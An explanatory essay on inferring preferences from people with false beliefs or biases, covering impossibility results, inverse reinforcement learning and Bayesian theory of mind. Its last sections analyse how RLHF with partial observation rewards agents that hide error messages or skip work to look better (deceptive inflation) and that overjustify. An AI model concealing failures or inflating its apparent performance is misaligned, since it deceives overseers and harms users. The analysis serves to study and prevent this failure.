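Economists who study this problem mostly assume that people choose what is best for them given their beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an AI could infer without that assumption. They use the word "planner" for the whole decision process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. In their setup, the AI knows the person's policy perfectly, so it can predict every action in every situation. It has to split that policy into a planner and a reward function.

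Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their proof gives one such planner, which produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. The observed policy therefore rules out no reward function. They conclude, using a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, that for any policy the AI adopts, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

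Observing someone in more varied environments doesn't help, which distinguishes this problem from ordinary ambiguity in IRL. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner who can choose the environments a person acts in needs only a few to recover the reward function, up to an added constant and a change of units. But this result assumes the person acts optimally in every environment, and someone with false beliefs may carry them into each new one.

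Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Consider a woman who usually carries an umbrella on wet days and sometimes gets caught out. The sensible account is that she wants to stay dry, dislikes carrying things and occasionally misjudges the weather. Three absurd accounts fit just as well:

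- She wants nothing, and behaves this way regardless.
- At each moment she values precisely the action she takes, and always does what she values most.
- At each moment she hates precisely the action she takes, and always does what she hates most.

An AI that already has her policy can write down any of the three accounts by adding a line or two of code. No account can be much shorter than the policy, because every account has to generate it, so the absurd accounts are close to the simplest possible. A fourth rival is the sensible account with both parts reversed, in which she wants to get wet and plans as badly as possible to do so. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program, so the AI can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its exact opposite.

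These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is the single character 0, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must state how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both across cultures and within them, about which behaviour is irrational, so any particular account includes judgements that the behaviour does not determine. This argument is plausible, but even without it the theorem about reversed preferences would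 be a serious obstacle.

This ambiguity matters for an assistant because it has to act on its account of what somebody wants. One account would lead it to get the woman soaked, and the other to keep her dry. An AI that only had to predict people could use either account. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the theorem, compares the situation to two physical theories that make identical predictions and so would serve a physicist equally well.

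The theorem leaves open whether an AI could work out what people want if it started with more assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions. Quite weak ones would rule out the absurd accounts. An AI could assume that people want something, sometimes make mistakes, and do better than chance at getting what they want.

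None of these assumptions rules out either umbrella carrier, since both are sensible people with ordinary wishes. To tell them apart, the AI must know or assume something more specific about what each one believed. Even if it knew which forecast they read, it would still need an assumption about how people turn forecasts into beliefs. It could also ask them, but their answers are further behaviour, and taking them as sincere and accurate is another assumption, though usually a reasonable one. All methods that estimate beliefs and rewards together rely on assumptions of this kind.

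### How much an error in the human model matters

Any assumptions an AI makes about people will be partly wrong, so it matters how much those errors change the reward it infers. If someone values an umbrella at 2, the AI infers their loss from getting wet by dividing 2 by the chance of rain it thinks they had in mind. If the person believed 0.2 and the AI assumes 0.21, it infers a loss of about 9.5 instead of 10, which is harmless. The same error of one percentage point matters much more for rarer risks. Someone who pays 2 to avoid a danger they put at 0.01 must expect to lose 200 if it happens, but an AI that assumes they put it at 0.02 infers a loss of only 100.

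*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the error in the inferred reward to stay below a chosen threshold. Broadly, a wrong behavioural model is acceptable if the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with nearly the same reward function. Assuming 0.21 instead of 0.2 passes this test, because the person then looks like someone who minds getting wet slightly less. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

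Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a similar conclusion about the worst case but a more hopeful one about the average. Their worst-case theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to fire a thruster. For any set of demonstrations and any model of the demonstrator, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and for every reward, and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared error possible. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model on exactly the actions in the data and almost nowhere else. As Hong and colleagues say, real people are unlikely to err in such a contrived way.

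Their average-case theorem excludes such people by assuming that a person's choice probabilities respond smoothly to their reward function, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × D,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and D is the average difference between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, over the situations the person encounters. (The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.) So a better human model guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The smoothness condition is not always true, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks it.

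They also derive a limit on D for people who are wrong about what their actions will do. The limit is proportional to Δ, the largest total error in the probabilities that a person assigns to the results of an action. With five possible actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 1,000 × Δ. This is too loose to be reassuring about any particular person, but the limit does shrink as the person's beliefs become more accurate.

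The experiments are more encouraging. In one, simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal, past lava, and 30% of their moves went in a direction they hadn't chosen. Some underestimated this risk and headed for the distant goal when a safer reward was nearby. An AI that assumes they know the odds can mistake their confidence for a stronger desire to reach the goal. As the AI's model of the people became less accurate, the error in the reward it inferred grew less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues then had 10 people play Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI had to infer where they were trying to land. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the players from a near-perfect player towards the policy that imitated real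 people.

The test was modest, with ten players and one unknown number, the position of the pad. A more basic limit is that an AI in use can't calculate D, because D compares the person with the model at the person's true reward function, which the AI doesn't know. Hong and colleagues could measure the error because they had placed the landing pad themselves. If an AI wrongly assumes that the first umbrella carrier's belief is 0.5, it will infer a loss of 4 and then predict all of their choices correctly, so the data won't reveal that its model of the person is badly wrong.

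### After the person learns the truth

Mistaking a false belief for a value may do little harm while the belief lasts. If a man keeps walking across town to a café that has closed, an assistant might conclude that he enjoys the walk. As long as he thinks the café is open, the assistant will correctly predict that he sets out each morning, and may helpfully clear his calendar for the trip.

Once he hears that the café has closed, he would stay at home, but an assistant that has recorded the walk as something he values keeps planning it. The first umbrella carrier has the same problem on the day of the 0.9 forecast. An assistant that has concluded that the loss is 4 leaves the umbrella behind when carrying it costs 5, although the person, after reading the forecast, would have accepted a cost of up to 9.

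A person who keeps choosing for themselves would soon provide evidence against the assistant's account. Delegation can remove that evidence, because if the assistant already packs the bag or books the taxi, the person makes fewer of the choices that would expose the mistake and may never see the forecast that would have prompted them to object. An assistant that separately estimated what the man believed could cancel the walk as soon as he learned about the café. An assistant that has only a reward function that includes a fondness for walking has no reason to treat the news as relevant.

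## Estimating beliefs and preferences together

An AI watching the man on his way to the closed café can try to work out what he believed as well as what he wanted. In most methods, the AI posits a reward function and a set of beliefs, computes how a person with both would act, and repeats this for many combinations. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the combinations that make the observed actions likely. If the man reads the notice on the door and goes straight to another café, a wish for coffee and a false belief that the first café was open explain his actions better than a taste for walking.

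Psychologists call people's ability to explain each other's behaviour through beliefs and desires "theory of mind". Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a computer model of that ability using this recipe. Write s for the situation, o for what the person sees, b₀ and b₁ for their beliefs before and after seeing it, R for their reward function and a for their action. For a single action, the calculation that Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues set out in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017) is

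P(R, b₀, b₁, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, R) × P(b₁ | b₀, o) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, R, s),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each factor on the right carries an assumption:

- P(a | b₁, R) describes planning. The person is Boltzmann-rational, given what they believe.
- P(b₁ | b₀, o) describes learning. The person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- P(o | s) describes perception. The person notices whatever is in their line of sight.
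- P(b₀, R, s) gives the odds before the AI has seen any action. Baker and colleagues spread them roughly evenly over a grid of possible beliefs and rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because the method assumes in advance how beliefs and rewards produce actions. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated beliefs and rewards can be wrong too.

### The student and the food trucks

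In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat Korean food.

Since he turned back, he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. He therefore can't have walked past the Korean truck to get Lebanese food, so he was probably hoping for the Mexican truck, which never appears. A method that used only his final choice would fail to identify his favourite food.

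We can infer less from his path about how strong the hope and the preference were. Suppose the detour takes 2 units of effort, and its expected benefit is the probability he assigns to the Mexican truck being there multiplied by how much more he likes Mexican food than Korean. Suppose also that there are four possible students, all equally likely at first, and that β = 1.

| Chance he gives the Mexican truck | Extra value of Mexican food | Expected benefit minus cost | Probability of making the detour | Probability of this account after the detour |
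|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | −1.6 | 17% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 | 60% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 | almost 100% | 44% |

The detour raises the probability that he was hopeful from 50% to about 70%, and the probability that he strongly prefers Mexican food from 50% to about 66%. The two estimates depend on each other. If the AI later learns that he gave the Mexican truck only a 0.1 chance, the probability of a strong preference rises to 75%, because only a strong preference would make the detour worthwhile at such low odds.

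Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to watch animations of this kind and rate, on a seven-point scale, how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the hidden spot. Across 54 scenarios, the model's correlation with people's average ratings was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a version in which the student always knew where every truck was, and 0.61 and 0.39 for a version in which he never updated his beliefs.

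The 2017 paper reports similar correlations, 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, across 73 scenarios with the same design and number of participants. It also compares the full model with a simple rule based on how the student moved towards or away from each truck. The rule predicted people's judgements of his beliefs about as well as the model did, with a correlation of 0.77, but was much less accurate for desires (0.62). In a second experiment, 176 people were told what a walker preferred and asked to infer from his path where three hidden food carts stood. The correlation with their judgements was 0.91 for the full model and 0.61 for the movement rule.

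Correlations like these show that the model's inferences resemble people's, but they can't show whether those inferences are correct, because the student was an animated figure with no real beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may well plan efficiently when walking towards food, and that observers may wrongly expect the same efficiency in other settings. An AI that copied human judgements would make the same mistake.

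The observer can separate the walker's beliefs from his desires mostly because the walker's view changes. He acts both before and after he can see the far spot, and the observer knows what was visible at each point. Robots can use the same information in real rooms. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used several cameras to track people and cups. Its system assumes that a person still believes a cup is where they last saw it, so if somebody moves the cup while its owner is away, the system attributes a false belief to the owner. It can do this before the owner does anything, but it will be wrong if a colleague has phoned the owner to say where the cup went.

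### False beliefs and temptation

Ignorance is only one reason people fail to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and steps of one day, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these count as about $3.44 and $3.23. Only some of the people in the model foresee such reversals and plan around them.

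Suppose someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café when a shorter one passes a doughnut shop. They may be avoiding temptation. Or, if the long route passes a closed noodle shop, they may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The AI's conclusion about noodles depends on what it thinks they knew. If they thought the shop was open, they probably like noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, the AI can't infer anything about noodles from their route.

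Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route. Another 31 explained a route on which someone headed for the café but ended up in the doughnut shop. In both cases, the model's three leading explanations matched people's, with false beliefs and plain preferences rated above temptation.

In another test, 50 people saw someone eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the diner really preferred the café, since the doughnut visits could be lapses. Of the 50 people, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven points, so they may have been evenly split.

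Because the model has data from only three meals, its starting assumptions strongly affect its results. Its 59% estimate rises if the researchers give random error a lower prior probability. They also use independent priors for beliefs and rewards, so the model leaves out wishful thinking, such as people expecting the noodle shop to be open because they want noodles.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

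People can see everything that matters and still be wrong about what their actions will do. A driver on an icy road may brake too late because they misjudge the grip. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first estimate such beliefs by watching a person perform tasks whose reward is already known and searching for the beliefs about cause and effect that would make the person's actions sensible. They then hold those beliefs fixed and infer what the person wants in a new task.

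Observing a person on one known task isn't enough to infer their beliefs. If a player is always trying to land a spacecraft at the left-hand flag, their actions fit the belief that every button leads straight to that flag. That belief doesn't explain what the player does when the target moves to the right. Using several tasks with different goals therefore rules out many absurd beliefs, as long as the person has the same beliefs in all of them.

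Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, which has nine possible landing sites. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, as in the study by Hong and colleagues, and the algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. The researchers then added a program that worked out what a player expected to happen when they pressed a button, and chose the control that would come closest to producing that result in the real game.

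With this help, the players landed significantly more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. The evidence about their beliefs is indirect, because nobody knows what the players really believed. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier whatever they believed.

The researchers tested the methods in a simulated grid world, where they could compare the inferred reward with the true one. Ordinary IRL, which assumed the simulated person understood the world correctly, failed to recover the reward, while the two-stage method recovered it accurately. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time, without any known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues also found that their own algorithm usually struggled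 to learn the right beliefs without known rewards.

Wu, Schrater, Pitkow and colleagues developed a similar method in neuroscience, called inverse rational control. They treat an animal's odd behaviour as a sensible response to a mistaken internal model of its task, and estimate that model from its actions. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies the idea to foraging, and *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends it to continuous movement. The method suits laboratory work well because the researchers have designed the task and know how it works.

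Perception adds a further complication. Someone reaching slowly for a glass in dim light may be unsure where it is or may dislike effort, and may also be moving partly to get a better view. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) report that their method can separate perceptual uncertainty from the costs of acting, even when people act both to learn and to reach a goal. They evaluated it on two classic control tasks and on data from two human experiments.

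### Assuming that people are mostly right

Often an AI has no tasks with known rewards. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates the reward and the person's internal model of the world together. Since actions alone can't distinguish a high reward from false optimism, the method adds a prior that favours people with accurate beliefs. The prior takes the probability that the person's model gives to what actually happened and raises it to a power λ. A larger λ means a stronger assumption that the person's beliefs are accurate.

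The two umbrella carriers illustrate this effect. They behave identically, but the first puts the chance of rain at 0.2 and the second at 0.5. Suppose it rained on two of the last ten mornings. The probability of that weather record is 0.2² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.0067 under the first person's belief and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 under the second's. The prior favours neither belief with λ = 0, but it favours the first by about 7 to 1 with λ = 1 and by about 47 to 1 with λ = 2. If λ is positive and the AI is serving the second person, more weather records like this one will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

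Wei and colleagues say that the prior reduces the ambiguity "to some extent", but their main interest is performance. When λ is large, the AI in effect plans for the worst case wherever it has no demonstrations. In simulated robot-control tasks, their algorithms outperformed the leading methods for learning from a fixed set of recordings. These results are good evidence that the method can imitate skilled demonstrators, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a false belief.

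### Learning people's mistakes from data

All these methods need a researcher to decide what kinds of mistakes people make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of deciding wrongly with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An AI that wrongly attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might even delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

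Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planning process with a neural network, which took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. Their simulated demonstrators moved around a grid and were biased. Some misjudged the odds that a move would go wrong, some were short-sighted, and some gave in to nearby temptations. In one version, the researchers trained the network on tasks with known rewards, then searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour on other tasks. In another, they had no known rewards and pushed the network towards near-optimal planning. This helps rule out the explanation that the demonstrator wants the opposite of what it seems to want and plans as badly as possible.

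Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and its errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, even when some rewards were known. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of human rationality worked better. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems would need a middle ground between learning from data and using what researchers already know about human biases.

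The failure came largely from the networks available in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve with better ones. The improved algorithms would still assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people have rules of thumb for particular tasks. For example, someone may be overconfident about deadlines but overcautious when driving.

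### Asking people what they believe

An AI can also ask people what they believe. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should ask people for their probabilities instead of assuming them. If the person said how likely they thought rain was, the AI could tell which of the two umbrella carriers it was serving.

Economists often pay people for accuracy to encourage honest answers. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) develops an algorithm that learns an expected-utility maximiser's beliefs without giving them a reason to lie. In a standard payment scheme, a person states a probability r that it will rain, then loses (1 − r)² dollars if it rains and r² dollars if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not it rains, they lose the least on average by stating their true belief.

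This scheme has the same weakness as a bet. A dollar is worth four times as much to the second umbrella carrier on a dry day, so their expected loss is 0.5 × (1 − r)² + 0.5 × 4r², which is smallest at r = 0.2. They would therefore give the same answer as the first carrier. An unpaid answer would be more useful if this person has no reason to mislead the AI and can put a number on what they think. Putting a number on a belief is easier for tomorrow's rain than for the effect of a thruster.

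### People who are still learning

Reddy and colleagues assume that a player's beliefs stay fixed, but people often learn what they like, or how to get it, while the AI is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that sees a learner's actions but not the rewards the learner receives. What the AI can infer depends on how the person learns.

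The human may be a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. The AI can then find a good action by copying the human's last action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the human faces the same choice each time, the AI's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the human's.

But the AI may learn nothing else, however long it watches. Someone who orders the same dish every day may love it and hate the rest of the menu, or may like everything equally. An AI that had to order for them when the dish had sold out would have no basis for choosing another.

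The other possibility is a Boltzmann-rational learner, whose estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate but who keeps making occasional mistakes. As with comparisons in RLHF, the AI can work out the differences in reward from how often the person chooses each option. Suppose β = 1 and thrillers are worth 2 more than comedies to a new subscriber to a film service. For the first 20 evenings the subscriber doesn't know which they prefer and picks each equally often, and after that they choose thrillers 88% of the time. The AI's estimate of the difference is about 1.4 after 100 evenings, because the early choices are still a fifth of the data, and about 1.9 after 1,000.

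Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way when the learner's own estimates improve fast enough and the learner keeps choosing every option often enough. They conjecture, but have not proved, that an AI can efficiently match the learner's eventual policy under their measure of the difference between policies. The guarantee also requires the learner's estimates to approach the truth, so it covers a subscriber who learns what they like by watching films, but not someone who avoids thrillers for life because they wrongly expect to hate them.

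### Whether a belief model can explain anything

The models in these experiments can be tested because they rule out some behaviour, whereas a model with no restrictions on the beliefs it could attribute to people could explain anything they did. In the food-truck study, five of the 78 scenarios showed a student taking the long way round to look at the hidden spot when a shorter way was available. No combination of beliefs and desires in the model could explain this, and these scenarios produced most of the model's largest errors.

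Passing such tests doesn't show that the inferred beliefs are correct, since both accounts of the umbrella carrier would pass. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know what people believe. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, had teams of three search a collapsed building in Minecraft for victims. Players could leave numbered blocks outside rooms to tell teammates what was inside. Two players had a key in which block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here", while the third unknowingly had a key with the meanings swapped.

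The AI saw which victims had come into each player's view and which blocks the player then put down. It identified the player with the odd key significantly more often than chance, and about as accurately as human observers, although the comparison with humans covered only 12 missions. The AI could assume that the players were trying to inform their teammates, so the experiment shows that an AI can detect a planted belief when it already knows roughly what people want.

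An assistant in everyday use can run a small experiment by telling the person what it knows. If the man stops walking across town when he hears that the café has closed, he probably wanted coffee. If he keeps going, he probably likes the walk. The same test might not distinguish between the umbrella carriers.

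## What feedback teaches when the evaluator sees only part

In the café example, an AI watched a man walk to a closed café and drew conclusions from what he did. In RLHF, a person watches the AI and gives feedback, which depends partly on what the person believes about the parts of the AI's work they didn't see. Lang and colleagues work out what an AI learns when its training doesn't account for those beliefs.

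### What standard RLHF infers

Their main example is the software assistant that can hide its error messages. It installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on Nvidia's chips. The CUDA installation can fail. If the assistant runs it normally, a failure leaves an error message in the log, which is all the evaluator sees. The assistant can instead add a short instruction that discards error messages.

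The drivers are worth 1, CUDA is worth 10, and a failed attempt costs 5. Hiding the failure costs a further r, because the user would rather know about it. Write h for the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. With r = 1 and h = 0.5, the possible outcomes are:

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
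|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | Both installed | 11 | 11 |

The first two outcomes produce the same log, so the evaluator values both at the average of 1 and −5.

When the evaluator compares a hidden failure with a visible one, they expect returns of −2 and −4, so with β = 1 they pick the hidden failure 88% of the time. Under standard RLHF, the AI assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it infers that hiding a failure makes it better by 2, when hiding actually makes it worse by 1. When the evaluator compares a hidden failure with no attempt, they pick each half the time, and the AI infers that the two are equally good. More comparisons would make the AI more certain of both mistakes.

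In general, let O(s) be what the evaluator sees when trajectory s happens, and let B(s′ | o) be the probability they give to trajectory s′ after seeing o. Standard RLHF with unlimited data then learns the observation return,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′,

up to an added constant. The derivation is the same inversion of the Boltzmann formula that recovers the true return when the evaluator sees everything. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a follow-up from 2025, treats this as the case in which the learner has no proper model of the evaluator's beliefs; a correct model can sometimes recover the true return.

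The AI then trains to score well on what it has learned. A policy's true value is its average true return, and its apparent value is its average observation return. Standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest apparent value. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, showing errors has a true and apparent value of 3.5. Hiding errors has a true value of 3 but an apparent value of 4.5, so RLHF favours the policy that hides them.

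### Two ways to look better

A trajectory's overestimation error is how much the evaluator overrates it, and its underestimation error is how much they underrate it. Each is zero if the evaluator doesn't err in that direction. In the table, the evaluator overrates the hidden failure by 3 and underrates the decision to stop by 3. A policy's errors are the averages of these errors over the trajectories it produces.

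Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates both failures with a child whose parents have asked for a clean house. The child inflates the result by sweeping dirt under the sofa, and overjustifies the work by repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents notice it. Walking through with the broom gives the parents accurate information, but it takes time and interrupts them while they watch television.

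Neither definition mentions intent. As Emmons told Filan, both cover an AI that finds by trial and error that some behaviour gets better feedback, even if it has no idea what the evaluator believes. The definition of deception is therefore broader than the everyday one, but easier to apply, since nobody has to establish what the AI was thinking.

An agent that does nothing leaves the user ignorant of many things, but it would be odd to call that deception. The definitions therefore count only errors about the return, and only when those errors differ from the ones the best policy would produce. Filan points out that if the best policy happened to explain its work unusually well, an ordinary policy that explained less could count as deceptive. Emmons and his co-authors considered letting anyone who applies the definitions choose the reference policy, but decided that a poor choice could change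 the definitions' meaning too much.

### Why at least one of them must happen

The central theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal according to RLHF but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not choose.

The proof starts from an identity. The evaluator's error about any trajectory is either an overestimate or an underestimate, so averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

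apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. That difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. If it has more overestimation, it shows deceptive inflation, because its apparent value is also higher. If it has less underestimation, it shows overjustification, because its true value is also lower.

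In the CUDA example, switching from showing errors to hiding them raises the apparent value by 1 and lowers the true value by 0.5, so average overestimation rises by 1.5. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) states the general condition that a worse policy can look optimal only if the evaluation errs in its favour by enough to offset the loss in true return.

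The argument is little more than arithmetic. The substance is mostly in the earlier step, that RLHF favours whatever has the highest apparent value. The theorem doesn't predict how often RLHF will miss the best policy or how much harm will follow, but the arithmetic applies to any two policies where one looks better than the other and is worse. Filan suggests that the same trade-off would arise if people picked whichever AI looked best to them, and Emmons thinks the mathematics probably carries over.

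### When hiding an error pays

Hiding errors makes no difference when CUDA installs successfully, so the choice depends only on what the evaluator thinks after a failure. If the agent shows the error, the evaluator values the outcome at −4. If the agent hides it, they expect

1 − h(5 + r).

This is above −4 whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6 (about 83%), so even an evaluator who thinks that 80% of such logs hide a failure will reward the agent for hiding one. The threshold falls to 50% if hiding a failure harms the user by an extra 5, and to 10% if it harms the user by an extra 45. An evaluator who cares more about hidden failures therefore doesn't need to be as suspicious to deter the agent from hiding them.

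Lang and colleagues checked this with a simulated evaluator. They trained a reward model on the evaluator's choice probabilities, computed the best policy for that reward model, and repeated this for different values of h and r. The agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the values the formula predicts.

The example gets worse when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is below one third, the agent should stop after the drivers, because the expected cost of failure outweighs the benefit. Here are the values with a 10% chance of success and r = 1:

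| Policy | True value | Apparent value, h = 0.5 | Apparent value, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

At moderate suspicion, RLHF selects hiding. This counts as both failures, since average overestimation rises from 0 to 2.7 and average underestimation falls from 3 to 0. At high suspicion, RLHF selects the visible attempt, which is only overjustification. The agent openly makes an attempt that will probably fail, so that the evaluator knows it didn't make one secretly.

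RLHF never trains the agent to stop, however suspicious or trusting the evaluator is. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and a success produces a much better one. An agent that tries to install CUDA and hides errors therefore looks better on average than one that stops, as long as it has any chance of success.

### When a needless log pays

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time a failure always leaves an error message, but a success is silent unless the agent asks for a long, detailed log. Installing NumPy successfully is worth 5, and failing is worth −1. The user dislikes the long log, so it lowers the value of a success by r.

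A log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy installed silently or that the agent never tried. Write t for the evaluator's trust, the probability they give to a silent success. Suppose that NumPy installs successfully half the time and r = 1. Leaving out the value of Python, which is the same in every case, the three policies compare as follows:

- Installing NumPy silently is truly best, with a value of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.
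- Installing it with the long log is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The evaluator can see what happened, so its apparent value is also 1.5.
- Skipping NumPy is worth 0 but appears to be worth 5t.

RLHF can't pick the best policy here either. A silent success looks no better than skipping NumPy, and a failure looks worse, so skipping always has the higher apparent value. The real contest is between skipping and the long log. Skipping wins when 5t is above 1.5, or when trust is above 30%. The agent then gets credit for work it never did, which is deceptive inflation. When trust is below 30%, the agent installs NumPy with the long log, which is overjustification. For a success probability p, the threshold is

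t = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5.

The simulations mostly matched this formula too, but in four settings the trained agent used the long log where the formula predicted that it would skip NumPy.

Overjustification resembles what economists call costly signalling, such as earning a difficult qualification to prove one's ability. Emmons notes that the signaller normally bears the loss, whereas here the evaluator does. Filan suggests he might quite like an AI that took pains to keep him informed, even if it did the task somewhat less well. Emmons largely agrees. He regards overjustification less as a new danger than as a loss that comes with caution, and sees some hope in it, because the same training that rewards hiding failures also rewards revealing successes. That view is reasonable for the long NumPy log, which loses the user half a point, but harder to accept for the doomed CUDA installation, which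 loses them 3.5.

### Hiding bad luck, and avoiding lookalikes

An agent can also gain by hiding things it didn't cause. The following example has the same structure as a mathematical one in Lang and colleagues. A delivery van starts the day at one of two depots, and its tracker works only once the van is on the road. Starting at the first depot, which has flooded, gives a reward of −10. Visiting the second, which has parcels to collect, gives a reward of 1. A van that starts at the flooded depot can collect those parcels on its way, for a total of −9, or drive straight out, for −10.

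A van that starts at the flooded depot should collect the parcels. But the extra stop keeps the tracker silent for longer, which reveals to the dispatcher where the van started. If the van drives straight out, the dispatcher can't tell it from one that started at the second depot. If they consider both depots equally likely, they expect a return of −4.5. RLHF would favour driving straight out, which hides the bad start and leaves the parcels behind.

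Good luck has the opposite effect. Suppose starting at the first depot adds 10 to the return and stopping at the second subtracts 1. The van should drive straight out for a return of 10, but the dispatcher would expect only 4.5. If the van makes the pointless stop, the dispatcher can tell where it started and correctly value the trip at 9, so RLHF would favour the stop.

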